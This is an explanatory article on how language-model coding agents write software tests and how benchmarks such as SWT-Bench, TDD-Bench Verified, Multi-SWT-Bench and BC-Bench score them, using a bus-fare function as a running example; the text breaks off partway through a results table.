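# Test generation by language-model agents and how it is scored

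## Tests, coverage and mutants: the basic ideas

Test generation is the automatic writing of software tests, which are short programs that check whether other programs work. Tools for it existed well before large language models. Coding agents, which are language models that work in a loop with tools to read, edit and run code, now write tests as well as the code under test. Generating a test this way is easier than judging whether it is any good, because a test can run without error and check nothing that matters. Researchers score generated tests by whether they reproduce a known bug, how much of the program they run, how many deliberately planted faults they catch, and whether they help to pick a correct fix from several candidates. The same tests can score well on one measure and poorly on another, partly because "testing" covers several different jobs.

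### What a test is made of

Take a ticket machine on a bus. Children under six ride free and everyone else pays 3. The correct code is `0 if age < 6 else 3`, and as a Python function with one step to a line it looks like this:

```python
def fare(age):
    if age < 6:
        return 0
    else:
        return 3
```

A test supplies an input, runs the function and checks the result. The line `assert fare(5) == 0` is a complete test. It calls `fare` with the input 5 and contains an assertion, a condition that has to hold. If the function returns anything other than 0, Python raises an error and the test fails. *SWT-Bench* (Mündler, Müller and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for test writing, counts any error during the run as a failure and everything else as a pass. A misspelt name in the test also produces an error, so a failing test is weak evidence of a faulty program until someone has checked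 why it failed. A test suite is a set of tests.

The oracle is the part of a test that decides which result is correct. Here it is the comparison with 0, and whoever wrote it had to know that a five-year-old rides free. That is easy to find out for bus fares, because the company publishes its prices. The oracle problem is that for most real programs, nobody has a list of right answers, and working them out by hand takes a lot of work.

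Two oracles can look identical but deserve very different amounts of trust. One person might write `assert fare(5) == 0` after reading the price list, while another might run the function, see 0 and copy it into the same assertion. Mughal and Bilal (2026), in *LLM-Based Test Oracles*, reviewed 83 studies and sorted their oracles by what justifies a verdict. They note that an oracle copied from the code's own output catches later changes to the code but misses any bug already in it. Just over half of the studies used oracles that reach a verdict without an external specification.

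### Line and branch coverage

Coverage measures how much of a program the tests run. Line coverage is the share of executable lines that run at least once. Branch coverage is the share of decision outcomes that occur. An `if` has two outcomes, true and false, and full branch coverage requires both.

A test with age 5 runs the comparison and `return 0` but doesn't reach `return 3`. A second test with age 40 does, so together the two tests give full line and branch coverage.

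Line coverage and branch coverage can differ when one outcome of a decision has no code of its own. Suppose the programmer had set the price to 3, changed it to 0 if the age is under six, and then returned the price. A test at age 5 would run every line, but the comparison would never be false, so line coverage would be 100% and branch coverage 50%.

Coverage also depends on how the programmer lays out the code. The coverage.py manual page *Branch coverage measurement* explains that this Python tool records jumps from one line to another. If the whole fare rule is on one line, there is no jump to record, and a single test at any age gives 100% coverage. When the tool measures both lines and branches, it combines them into one percentage, so a reported "coverage" figure may include both.

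Neither measure depends on the oracle. Without the assertions, the calls `fare(5)` and `fare(40)` still give 100% coverage, although the tests then check almost nothing. This is the obvious reason to doubt coverage as a score, but whether coverage predicts bug finding in practice is an empirical question with its own literature.

### Mutants and the mutation score

Mutation testing addresses the weakness directly. A tool makes many copies of the program, called mutants, each with one small deliberate fault, such as `<` changed to `<=` or a 3 changed to a 4. A test kills a mutant by failing on it, and a mutant survives if no test in the suite kills it.

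The mutant `age <= 6` wrongly lets six-year-olds ride free. It returns 0 for age 5 and 3 for age 40, as the correct code does, so it survives a suite that tests only those two ages, even though the suite has perfect coverage. Adding `assert fare(6) == 3` kills the mutant, because it returns 0 for age 6.

To kill a mutant, a test has to reach the changed code, the input has to make that code compute something different, and the difference has to affect a value that an assertion checks. Coverage measures only whether tests reach the code. The table gives the return values for four mutants of the fare function, with ages as whole numbers.

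| Version | Age 5 | Age 40 | Age 6 | Tests that kill it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct code | 0 | 3 | 3 | |
| `age <= 6` | 0 | 3 | 0 | age 6 |
| `age >= 6` | 3 | 0 | 0 | all three |
| `return 4` in place of `return 3` | 0 | 4 | 4 | ages 40 and 6 |
| `age <= 5` | 0 | 3 | 3 | none |

The last mutant is different from the others. For whole numbers, "at most five" and "under six" mean the same thing, so no test can ever kill it. It is an equivalent mutant: its text differs from the original and its behaviour does not. (If the machine accepted an age of 5.5 the mutant would charge 3 for a free ride, and a test could catch it. Equivalence depends on which inputs are possible.)

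The mutation score is the share of mutants that a suite kills. *Sentinel* (2021) gives the textbook formula, which leaves equivalent mutants out of the count:

mutation score = mutants killed ÷ (all mutants − equivalent mutants)

Tests at ages 5 and 40 kill two of the three killable mutants, and adding a test at age 6 kills the third, for a score of 100%. In practice, according to *Sentinel*, people usually compute the score as if there were no equivalent mutants. The same suites then score 50% and 75%, and no additional test could raise the 75%.

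No general procedure can remove every equivalent mutant before scoring, because it is undecidable whether two programs behave alike on every input, as *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta* (2025) points out. Filters therefore catch some equivalent mutants and miss others. *Mutation Analysis* (2022) reports that 10% to 40% of generated mutants could be equivalent, so a suite with a raw score of 80% might miss a fifth of real faults or none of them. Comparing two suites on the same mutants is safer, because the equivalent mutants lower both scores equally.

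Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, kept a mutant only if a language model could produce, within a fixed number of attempts, at least one test that passed on the original program and failed on the mutant. This guarantees that every remaining mutant can be killed, but it also discards some real faults that were merely hard to detect.

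### Three jobs that share a name

So far, the fare code has been correct and `age <= 6` has been a deliberately planted fault. Now suppose the bus company installed the code with `age <= 6`. What a good test looks like then depends on the task and on what the test writer knows.

In regression testing, the writer assumes that the code is right and records what it does, so that the tests will fail if a later change breaks it. This requires only the code, and tools did it long before language models. Randoop, which Pacheco, Lahiri and colleagues described in *Feedback-directed random test generation* (2007), runs semi-random sequences of calls to Java code and turns the observed results into assertions. It can also find existing bugs, when a call breaks a general rule that the code should obey. EvoSuite, which Fraser and Arcuri presented in *EvoSuite* (2011), searches for a test suite with high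 coverage and adds assertions that summarise the code's current behaviour.

Given the faulty ticket machine, a tool that records behaviour would observe that `fare(6)` returns 0 and write `assert fare(6) == 0`. The test passes and adds to the coverage, but it would fail if someone fixed the bug. A test that must pass on the present version cannot catch a fault in that version, a problem that *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (Harman, O'Hearn and Sengupta, 2025) calls the Regression Only Trap.

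Exposing an unknown bug is a different task, because the code may be wrong and nobody has reported a fault. The test writer needs some idea of the intended behaviour from outside the code, such as from documentation, a comment, a function's name or general knowledge of how such programs should work. For example, nobody could tell from `age <= 6` alone that six-year-olds should pay, but a comment beside it reading "under six free" would make the fault clear.

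In *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?*, Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026) reviewed earlier evaluations of test writing by language models and found only one that considered what happens when the model is given buggy code. They also explain that mutation scores are no use in this case, because mutation testing needs a suite that passes on the unmutated program, and a test that exposes the bug fails on it. Removing the failing tests before computing the score would remove the tests that expose the bug.

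Charoosaei and colleagues tested a regression workflow on faulty code. They planted faults in 145 past changes to three large Python projects (SciPy, Qiskit and pandas) and had a model write tests without seeing the correct version. Between 8% and 17% of the tests, depending on the project, enforced the fault, and only 2.4% to 4.8% revealed it. The model had up to six turns to revise each test until it passed on the faulty code, so these figures reflect its tendency to treat the code as correct more than its ability to find bugs if asked to look for them.

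The remaining job is reproducing a reported bug. A passenger has filed an issue, which is a report in ordinary language: "My son is six and the machine gave him a free ticket, but only children under six ride free." The test writer has the code and the issue, but no fix yet. The writer can learn from the issue that something is wrong and roughly where. A good issue also describes what should have happened, which supplies the oracle. The writer still has to turn the issue into an input and an assertion.

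The test that does this is `assert fare(6) == 3`, the same line that killed the mutant. It fails on the installed code and will pass once somebody changes `<=` to `<`, which makes it a fail-to-pass test. Other tests behave differently across the fix, and Charoosaei and colleagues have a name for each pattern:

| Test | Installed code (`age <= 6`) | Fixed code (`age < 6`) | Pattern | Charoosaei and colleagues' name |
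|---|---|---|---|---|
| `fare(6) == 3` | fails | passes | fail-to-pass | fault-revealing |
| `fare(5) == 0` | passes | passes | pass-to-pass | weak |
| `fare(6) == 0` | passes | fails | pass-to-fail | fault-enforcing |
| `fare(6) == 2` | fails | fails | fail-to-fail | invalid |

Before the fix exists, the test writer can fill in only the column for the installed code. Both `fare(6) == 3` and `fare(6) == 2` fail there, so the writer has to read the issue correctly to tell which is right. The scorer has the fix and can fill in the other column. SWT-Bench bases its formal metrics on comparing the two columns.

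### What a coding agent adds

A language model only produces text, so a program called the scaffold, or the harness in some papers, supplies it with tools, instructions and feedback. The scaffold sends the model a description of the task. When the model replies with a request such as "open this file" or "run this command", the scaffold carries it out, adds the output to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back. This repeats until the model submits its work or reaches a limit.

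Rombaut (2026), in *Inside the Scaffold*, read the source code of 13 open-source coding agents. The number of tools available to the model ranged from none to 37, but every agent that let the model choose its own steps gave it some way to read, search, edit and execute code. Execution matters most for testing, because it lets an agent run its test, read the error and see whether the cause is the reported bug or a missing import. A model that can't execute code has to guess whether its test will fail on the present code.

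Agents built for repair were already writing scripts to reproduce bugs. *SWE-agent* (2024), which describes an early and influential repair agent, lists this as an ordinary subtask, along with finding the faulty lines and editing them. Turning that agent into a test writer took little more than new instructions. As *DPIAgent* (2026) describes them, the agent must reproduce the bug, write tests that fail on the current code and should pass once the issue is resolved, and confirm the failure before submitting.

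Test-writing scores therefore measure a model and its scaffold together. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) notes that a scaffold update can change which tools are available or when the loop stops, which can considerably alter an agent's behaviour even if the model stays the same. Two papers that test the same model with different scaffolds may well report different results and both be right.

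### How SWE-bench turns an issue into a task

Most of the evidence on reproduction tests comes from benchmarks derived from SWE-bench, which tests how well models repair code. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) starts from the usual workflow of open-source projects, in which someone files an issue and a developer responds with a pull request, a proposed set of changes that the project can merge. In the bus company example, the pull request would change `<=` to `<` and add a test at age six.

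SWE-bench draws its tasks from about 90,000 pull requests to 12 popular Python projects. To become a task, a pull request had to be merged, resolve an issue and change test files. It also needed at least one fail-to-pass test, which is a test that fails without the pull request's other changes and passes with them. This left 2,294 tasks. In each, the developers' code change is the reference fix and their tests are the reference tests.

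The model receives the issue text and the repository as it stood before the fix, but not the reference fix or the reference tests. The repositories average about 3,000 files of non-test code and the reference fixes average 33 changed lines, so much of the difficulty is in finding where to make the change. The benchmark applies the model's code change and runs two groups of tests, described in *SWE-bench Goes Live!* (2025). The FAIL_TO_PASS tests check that the bug is gone, and the PASS_TO_PASS tests check that nothing else broke. An issue counts as resolved only if all of these tests pass, and the resolve rate is the share of issues resolved.

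The best model in the original paper, Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of the issues. SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500 problems that software engineers screened for fairness. By February 2026 the leading score on this subset was 80.9%, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

That article also shows how much depends on the reference tests. OpenAI had engineers examine 138 Verified problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently, and they found serious flaws in the tests or the problem description in 59.4% of them. In one, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that does not appear in the issue, so a correct fix without a function of that name fails. The rate for the whole set is probably lower, because these 138 were problems that a strong model had trouble with. OpenAI also found contamination, since every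 frontier model it probed could reproduce the reference fix or exact details of the problem statement for some tasks, evidently from training data.

A benchmark of test writing can use the same material. The model still receives the issue and the old code, but it writes tests instead of a fix, and the benchmark uses the reference fix to judge them.

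## SWT-Bench and other benchmarks made from resolved issues

SWT-Bench applies this reversal to SWE-bench's tasks. The agent submits a patch that adds or changes tests. The evaluation program runs those tests on the old code, then runs them again after applying the reference fix, which the agent never sees. The agent's tests don't have to resemble the developers' tests. Mündler and colleagues point out that this method works for any repair task with a known fix, even if the developers wrote no tests for it.

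### From 2,294 tasks to 1,983

Mündler and colleagues removed 311 of SWE-bench's 2,294 tasks because the reference fix would not run without errors or some of the reference tests failed with the fix applied. In such a task, an agent's test could fail on the fixed code for reasons unrelated to the test.

The main causes were problems in the test environments. Some Django tests were flaky, passing on one run and failing on the next with the same code, because their HTTP requests occasionally returned a server error. In Sphinx, the tool that launched the tests blocked external programs they needed. Some SymPy tests timed out. Excluding the affected tasks leaves SWT-Bench with 1,983.

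The average issue is 318 words long (the longest has 8,756) and belongs to a repository with about 337,000 lines of code. The existing tests run about 70% of the lines in the code that the fix will change, but almost none of them is a fail-to-pass test. The developers typically added about three tests with their fix, two of them fail-to-pass. In 71% of cases they only added test functions, and in 28% they modified existing ones. This difference affects the coverage scores below.

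Most published scores are for one of two subsets. SWT-Bench Lite has 276 issues and corresponds to SWE-bench Lite, a smaller version of the repair benchmark. The Lite subset exists to save money. One run of SWE-agent with GPT-4 on it cost about $290 in 2024, and a run on all 1,983 tasks would have cost around $2,100 at the same rate. SWT-Bench Verified has 433 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified. Lite did not go through the screening that produced those 500, so a score on one subset does not reliably predict the score on the other.

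### Success rate

In the paper's notation, R is the old repository, X is the reference fix, and R ∘ X is the repository with the fix applied. The function exec(s, R) gives P if test s passes on R and F if it fails. Each test then makes one of four transitions:

| Transition | exec(s, R) | exec(s, R ∘ X) | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| F→P | F | P | at least one is necessary |
| P→P | P | P | harmless, earns nothing |
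| F→F | F | F | one is enough to lose the issue |
| P→F | P | F | one is enough to lose the issue |

A set of tests reproduces an issue if every test passes once the fix is applied and at least one of them failed before it. The success rate is the share of issues reproduced.

Every test must pass on the fixed code, so one wrong test can make a submission fail even if another test reproduces the bug. Suppose an agent working on the faulty ticket machine submits `fare(6) == 3` and `fare(5) == 1`. The first test reproduces the bug, but the second is wrong and fails on both versions, so the agent gets no credit for the issue.

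The rule that no generated test may fail on the fixed code made little difference in 2024. The best agent that Mündler and colleagues tried wrote a fail-to-pass test for 19.2% of the Lite issues and succeeded on 18.5%. *Multi-SWT-Bench* (Kusama, Nakashima and colleagues, 2026) used the same metrics on issues in eight programming languages and reported a much larger gap. Claude Opus 5, running in Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, wrote a fail-to-pass test for 79.4% of the issues and succeeded on 65.3%. For about one issue in seven, it reproduced the bug but did not succeed because another of its tests failed on the fixed code.

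The rule is strict for good reason, since a developer who adopted such a set would still see a failing test after fixing the bug. But it also treats one fix as the definition of correct behaviour. A test that expects different wording for an error message than the developers chose counts as wrong, even if the issue didn't specify the wording.

### Change coverage

SWT-Bench's other metric, change coverage, looks only at the lines that the reference fix touches. A modified line counts twice, once as a removed line in the old code and once as an added line in the fixed code. Lines count as executable if the existing tests or the reference tests run them at least once, which excludes documentation and configuration. Let Xr be the executable removed lines and Xa the executable added lines. Then:

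change coverage = (lines in Xr that run more often with the new tests + lines in Xa that run more often with the new tests) ÷ (|Xr| + |Xa|)

To decide whether a line runs "more often", the evaluation counts how many times it runs with the existing tests alone and with the generated tests added. It counts runs of removed lines on R and runs of added lines on R ∘ X. Mündler and colleagues exclude the roughly 1% of issues in which no test runs any changed line.

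Suppose the bus company's developer fixes the age limit and, in the same pull request, starts logging free rides:

```diff
 def fare(age):
-    if age <= 6:
+    free_below = 6
+    if age < free_below:
+        log("free ride")
         return 0
     else:
         return 3
```

The fix removes one executable line and adds three. The project already has one test, `fare(5) == 0`, and an agent adds `fare(6) == 3`.

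| Changed line | Code version | Runs with the existing test | Runs with the new test added |
|---|---|---|---|
| `if age <= 6:` | old | 1 | 2 |
| `free_below = 6` | fixed | 1 | 2 |
| `if age < free_below:` | fixed | 1 | 2 |
| `log("free ride")` | fixed | 1 | 1 |

Three of the four lines run more often than before, so change coverage is 75%. The fourth, the logging line, doesn't, because a six-year-old has to pay. The existing test already covered all four lines, so a metric that counted only newly covered lines would score the agent's test at zero, even though it reproduces the bug.

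The reference tests average only 72.0% on Lite, and the example shows one way this can happen. If the developer's test also used age 6, it would score 75% too. The logging line stays in the denominator because an existing test runs it, although the developer had no reason to test it again. An agent that added a second test at age 5 would score 100%, higher than the developer, without checking anything new about the bug.

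Developers' tests can lose credit under this definition in other ways. A developer may change only the expected value in an existing test, which then runs the same lines the same number of times as before. Python also runs import lines and function headers once, when it loads a file, so extra tests in the same run don't raise those counts. Developers could therefore test their changes thoroughly and still score 72%.

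Change coverage is more useful for understanding failures. When the best 2024 agent failed to reproduce an issue, its tests exercised 18.0% of the changed lines, compared with 69.4% when it succeeded. Most of its failed tests seem to have missed the relevant code altogether. For Claude Opus 5 in *Multi-SWT-Bench*, the figures are 37.4% and 58.9%. The comparison is loose because the issues differ, but it suggests that current agents more often find the right code and then check the wrong thing.

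### TDD-Bench Verified: the same issues, scored differently

Ahmed, Hirzel and colleagues (2024) at IBM built a second benchmark, *TDD-Bench Verified*, from much the same material. They designed it for test-driven development, the practice of writing tests before the code that will satisfy them. They started from the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified and dropped 7 whose environment they could not recreate. They then ran the developers' own tests through their evaluation program and dropped 44 more problems because those tests did not go from failing to passing or covered none of the reference fix. This was a notable number, since human annotators had already vetted all 500. The final benchmark has 449 issues.

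As in SWT-Bench, Ahmed and colleagues count an issue as reproduced when at least one submitted test fails on the old code and none fails on the fixed code. But to measure coverage, SWT-Bench runs the existing tests along with the new ones and subtracts the existing tests' coverage, while Ahmed and colleagues identify each test function a patch contributes, along with its enclosing class, and run only those functions. They count a changed line as covered if a submitted test runs it, even if an older test does too.

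They then combine the two measurements into one number, the tddScore:

score for one issue = (1 if the tests reproduce the issue, otherwise 0) × (changed lines that the tests run ÷ all changed lines)

The benchmark score is the average over all issues, multiplied by 100. In the bus example, the test at age 6 earns 0.75. A test that ran every changed line without reproducing the bug would earn nothing, so an agent can't gain points by running code without checking anything. The single score is somewhat ambiguous, since an agent could get 50 by reproducing half of the issues with full coverage or two thirds of them with 75% coverage.

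By this measure, model-written tests that reproduced their issue covered more than 90% of the changed lines, similar to the developers' tests. SWT-Bench's figure for developers' tests is lower, at 72.0%. Much of the gap probably comes from SWT-Bench's comparison with the existing test suite, although the two figures also come from different selections of issues, and Ahmed and colleagues excluded issues with zero coverage. The 72.0% figure therefore doesn't show that developers leave more than a quarter of their changes untested.

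The best model in that study, GPT-4o, reproduced 23.6% of the issues, close to the best results on SWT-Bench Lite at the time.

### Where scores stand

Scores have risen considerably since the public leaderboard at swtbench.com opened in December 2024. At that time, LogicStar's *Introducing the SWT-Bench Leaderboard!* (2024) presented agents that reproduced fewer than one in five issues. Nine months later, LogicStar's *SWT-Bench Verified* (2025) reported a success rate of 84% on the Verified subset, compared with 75.8% for the previous leader, the open-source agent project OpenHands.

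LogicStar, a company that sells automated bug fixing, created SWT-Bench with researchers at ETH Zurich, so it set this record on its own benchmark. The leaderboard's maintainers rerun submitted tests, which is a good check on outside entrants but a weaker one on LogicStar. The data and evaluation code are public, so other people can check submitted tests too. I worry less about miscalculated scores than about how well LogicStar knows the scoring rules, since a team that helped write them knows better than anyone how to score well.

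The 84% also reflects LogicStar's whole system more than any one model. The system combined several agents and models with LogicStar's own code-analysis tools, and refined fixes and tests together. Salesforce's *TEX* later scored above 84.0% using four copies of an agent that ran their fixes and tests against one another's.

In March 2026, DevstralTestGen, which uses Mistral AI's Devstral 2 model, had the highest success rate on the Lite subset of the SWT-Bench leaderboard, at 89.1%. IBM's e-Otter++ had 52.5%, but the two may not be comparable. The leaderboard appears to rank DevstralTestGen and ByteDance's AEGIS separately because they write stand-alone scripts that reproduce the bug, rather than tests that fit into the project's test framework. Writing these scripts is easier because the agent doesn't need to learn how the project organises its tests. DevstralTestGen and e-Otter++ have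 nearly the same change coverage, at 57.6% and 56.4%.

Models are easier to compare when the scaffold is fixed. OpenHands uses a fixed scaffold in its OpenHands Index, which launched in early 2026 with nine models and uses SWT-Bench for its software-testing category. Claude Opus 4.5 led that category at launch. Three months later, Michelini and Neubig called Claude "the run-away winner" on testing in *The OpenHands Index*, while many models did well at repairing Python issues.

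Kusama and colleagues give the most detailed figures for newer models, from September 2026. They ran four scaffolds on 340 issues, without web access. Codex is OpenAI's coding agent, and MSWE-agent and MOpenHands are multilingual versions of SWE-agent and OpenHands. The table shows success rates for some of their 12 combinations:

| Model | Scaffold | All languages | Python | Java | C++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
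| Claude Opus 5 | Claude Code | 65.3% | 82.5% | 50.0% | 52.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Codex | 56.5% | 67.5% | 50.0% | 45.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | MOpenHands | 57.9% | 67.5% | 37.5% | 42.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | MSWE-agent | 31.2% | 42.5% | 42.5% | 17.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | MOpenHands | 55.3% | 62.5% | 45.0% | 42.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | MSWE-agent | 11.8% | 20.0% | 15.0% | 2.5% |

Scores here depend heavily on the scaffold. DeepSeek-V4-Flash scores 11.8% in MSWE-agent and 55.3% in MOpenHands, where it is about level with GPT-6 Astra in Codex. MOpenHands gave the best result for all four models tested in more than one scaffold. The researchers did not run Claude Opus 5 or GPT-6 Astra in it, so the table may understate what those models can do.

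The Python column is the closest to SWT-Bench Verified. The full benchmark draws on 2,132 tasks. Multi-SWE-bench, the repair benchmark it builds on, has 1,632 tasks in the other seven languages, so the remaining 500 are almost certainly SWE-bench Verified. However, judging by the percentages, only 40 of the 340 issues were in Python. Claude Opus 5 solved 33 of them, and the 95% interval of roughly 68% to 91% is too wide to tell whether a single current model in an ordinary scaffold has caught up with LogicStar's combination of agents from 2025.

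### Contamination

SWE-bench's issues, fixes and tests are public and date from 2023 or earlier, so a model may have been trained on them. Recalling the reference fix would greatly help a model write tests, because the fix shows how the corrected code will behave, and recalling the reference tests would help even more. OpenAI found that frontier models could recall details of some SWE-bench Verified tasks. This finding also applies to SWT-Bench Verified, which uses the same issues.

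In 2024, Mündler and colleagues tested whether GPT-4 performs better on issues created before its training data ends in April 2023. They compared all the issues created after that date with a random sample of equal size from before it. GPT-4 wrote the tests from a single prompt, without working as an agent. It produced a fail-to-pass test for 8.4% of the earlier issues and 4.8% of the later ones, and change coverage was 35.9% in both groups. The difference in performance was not statistically significant (p ≈ 37%).

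This is weak evidence for or against an effect of contamination. The percentages fit groups of 83 issues, which would make the comparison seven issues against four. If memorisation really had raised the rate from 4.8% to 8.4%, a comparison of this size would give a statistically significant result only about 15% of the time. The experiment could have reliably detected only a much larger effect.

Mündler and colleagues also argued that contamination would not distort their main comparison, because all the methods in it used GPT-4 and should have benefited to a similar degree. That seems right for their paper, but the argument doesn't apply to today's leaderboard, where entries use different models with different training data. Nobody can repeat the before-and-after comparison for current models either, because every issue in SWT-Bench is older than their training cutoffs.

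Developers also compete unusually hard on this set of issues. On the repair version, Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) recorded 97.0% for Claude Opus 5 by September 2026. Some of that score surely reflects skill, and some may reflect recall. A rolling benchmark of recent issues would better separate skill from recall, as Mündler and colleagues suggested, but its scores would not be comparable between editions unless someone reran all the older systems.

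### Java, C++ and the advantage of Python

All the benchmarks so far, apart from *Multi-SWT-Bench*, use the same 12 Python projects, so it is unclear how much of the progress carries over to other code. In *Multi-SWT-Bench*, results for Python were above the all-language average in each of the 12 combinations of model and scaffold, while those for C++ and Go were always below it.

Kusama and colleagues' results can't show how much of this is due to the languages themselves. On average, the C++ projects and developers' test patches are the largest among the eight languages, at 994,000 lines of code and 294 changed lines. The Python test patches average 24 lines. Python is also common in training data, and people have tuned many scaffolds on Python tasks. Contamination could contribute too, because the Python issues are so well known. The results do show that an agent's Python score tends to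 overstate its ability in other languages.

Java code must be compiled before it can run, which makes reproduction tests harder to score than in Python. Suppose the fix for the ticket machine adds a method, `isFree`, and the reproduction test calls it. On the old code, a Python test would run until it reached the missing method and then fail with an error, but a Java test would not compile. *Reproduction Test Generation for Java SWE Issues* (Ahmed and Shinnar, 2026) counts such a build error as a test failure, so the Java test is treated the same way as the Python one. This rule doesn't reward a test that misspells a name, because that test won't compile on the fixed code either.

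TDD-Bench-Java draws on the Java tasks in two multilingual repair benchmarks, 128 from Multi-SWE-bench and 165 from SWE-PolyBench. It includes only tasks where the developers' tests failed when run on the code before the fix and passed when run on the code after it. After duplicates were removed, the benchmark had 250 issues from 13 projects.

A Java version of e-Otter++ reproduced 43.6% of the Java issues with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 46.4% with GPT-5.2. The Python version had reached 52.5% on SWT-Bench Lite with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an older and generally weaker model. This is another sign that Java issues are harder for these systems, though the two versions of e-Otter++ differ in several ways.

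Python and Java projects differ in where developers put tests. In the Python projects of TDD-Bench Verified, developers created a new test file for less than 1% of the issues. In the open-source Java projects, about 15% of the issues involved tests in new files, and in a private set of 150 industrial issues, most tests were in new files. A test writer that adds a function to an existing Python file can reuse the file's imports and set-up code. In a new Java file, it has to choose the package, imports and location, and an incompatible package can stop the build. Ahmed and Shinnar collected the private set partly to avoid contamination, which no public benchmark can rule out.

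*OmniCode* (2026) builds 1,794 tasks in Python, Java and C++ from 494 resolved issues in 28 repositories. The tasks cover bug fixing, test writing, responding to code review and fixing style violations. It reports that agents perform especially poorly on test writing and style. Ahmed and Shinnar note that its test-writing task does not check whether the tests reproduce the issue on the code before the fix. Its test-writing scores therefore can't be treated as success rates.

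### BC-Bench and repeated runs

Most of the scores above come from one attempt per issue. A language model's output is partly random, and an agent makes many choices in a row, so a second attempt at the same issue can end differently. Microsoft's BC-Bench measures this variation. Its tasks are in AL, the programming language of the company's business-management software, Business Central, and the agent has to write a fail-to-pass test.

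Microsoft's *Test Generation* leaderboard gives two figures for each model, all running in GitHub Copilot:

| Model | Mean success rate (95% interval) | Solved in all five runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 60.4% (58.6–62.0%) | 37.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.5% (43.4–48.9%) | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 45.3% (42.6–48.1%) | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 44.0% (40.8–48.5%) | 16.8% |

The mean is the success rate averaged over the runs, and it estimates the chance that a single run on a randomly chosen task succeeds. The last column, labeled pass^5 on the leaderboard, is the share of tasks on which all five runs succeeded. The similar-looking pass@5 is much more lenient because it requires only one success in five. Snorkel AI (2026) uses the same notation for three runs on its own coding benchmark.

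Claude Opus 4.6 solves 60.4% of tasks on average and 37.6% in all five attempts. If it had the same 60.4% chance on every task, it would be expected to solve about 8% of them five times in a row (0.604⁵). If it always solved some tasks and never solved the others, both figures would be 60.4%. The actual result lies between these extremes. On the 62.4% of tasks that it doesn't solve every time, it succeeds in about 37% of its attempts on average. Those tasks could include some that it never solves and others that it solves most of the time, but the proportions can't be determined from the two published figures.

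The overall score can stay steady even when individual results vary. The interval for Claude Opus 4.6 is less than four points wide, so another set of runs on these tasks would probably give a similar mean. But the published percentages are consistent with a benchmark of 101 tasks, and a different selection of 101 AL issues could easily move the mean by six points or more. The interval seems to reflect variation between runs but not variation from Microsoft's choice of tasks.

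Claude Opus 4.6 had a mean of 62.8% with a custom agent called ALTest, compared with 60.4% without it. The all-five figure was 39.6% with ALTest and 37.6% without it, a difference of two tasks. I wouldn't conclude from this that ALTest is better, because the intervals for the means overlap and the two results come from different versions of the benchmark.

The mean is the right figure for a developer who will read a single test and decide whether to keep it. A company that runs the agent unattended on every new issue has more reason to care about pass^5. The agent can also be run several times to keep the best test, but nobody can run the check that would identify the best one until a fix exists. Mündler and colleagues measured the effect of this limit with GPT-4 on SWT-Bench Lite. One attempt succeeded on 9.4% of issues. Choosing the best of five attempts raised this to 20.3% when the reference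 fix was used to choose, and to 14.1% when the method had to choose without seeing the fix.

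## How agents write tests that reproduce a reported bug

In ordinary use, an agent writes a reproduction test before anyone has written the fix. It can run the test on the current code and see it fail, but it can't tell whether the reported bug or a mistake in the test caused the failure.

It is easier to write a test that fails than one that reproduces the bug. When Mündler and colleagues ran LIBRO, the method that reached 14.1% by choosing among five attempts, with GPT-4, it produced at least one failing test for 60.1% of the issues in SWT-Bench Lite but a fail-to-pass test for only 15.2%. *AssertFlip* (Khatib, Mathews and Nagappan, 2025) lists many reasons a model's test can fail that are unrelated to the bug, including syntax errors, missing imports, calls to functions that don't exist and placeholders such as `assert False`. On the faulty ticket machine, the misspelt `fair(6) == 3`,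 the mistaken `fare(6) == 2` and the correct `fare(6) == 3` all fail.

An agent writing a test for a reported bug has no fix to run the test against, so researchers have tried several substitutes. The agent can compare the test's error message with the issue, write a test that passes on the buggy code and then reverse its assertion, or write a trial fix and run the test against that. These methods come after the agent has found the relevant code and got the test to run.

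### From issue to test, step by step

*ReProAgent* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) works through an issue from Django, a Python framework for building websites. Django can attach labels, called `extra_tags`, to messages that a site shows its users. Someone noticed that an empty-string label became `None` after Django stored the message and loaded it again.

The agent first looks for the code involved. Searching for names from the issue leads to a class called `MessageEncoder`, which stores the label only if the condition `if obj.extra_tags:` holds. Python treats an empty string as false, so the encoder drops the label, and on loading Django fills the gap with its default, `None`. That is the cause, and it also gives the agent a plan for the test: create a message with an empty label, encode it, decode it and check the label. The agent still has to know that these classes need some Django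 settings before they will work. Without its imports, and slightly shortened, the test looks like this:

```python
def test_empty_label_survives():
    if not settings.configured:
        settings.configure()
    before = Message(10, "Saved", extra_tags="")
    stored = MessageEncoder().encode(before)
    after = MessageDecoder().decode(stored)
    assert after.extra_tags == ""
```

The agent then runs the test. If the assertion fails because the label is `None`, the failure matches the issue. If the test fails because a module is missing, the agent fixes the test and runs it again.

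This issue is easier than many, because the person who filed it included code that triggers the bug and named the faulty check. Two earlier systems, LIBRO and Issue2Test, still failed to reproduce it in Zhang and colleagues' experiments.

Most earlier systems are pipelines, fixed programs that call a language model at set points. In an agent such as SWE-agent, the model chooses what to do next. Both follow much the same steps, and recent systems mix the two designs.

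### What GPT-4 could do in 2024

Mündler and colleagues compared several methods using the same model, GPT-4, on the 276 issues of SWT-Bench Lite:

| Method | Issues with a failing test | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| One prompt, standard edit format | 38.8% | 3.6% |
| One prompt, tolerant edit format | 55.4% | 9.4% |
| AutoCodeRover (repair agent) | 43.8% | 9.1% |
| Aider (repair agent) | 57.6% | 12.7% |
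| LIBRO | 60.1% | 14.1% |
| SWE-agent | 48.2% | 15.9% |
| SWE-agent, told to run its tests | 46.4% | 18.5% |

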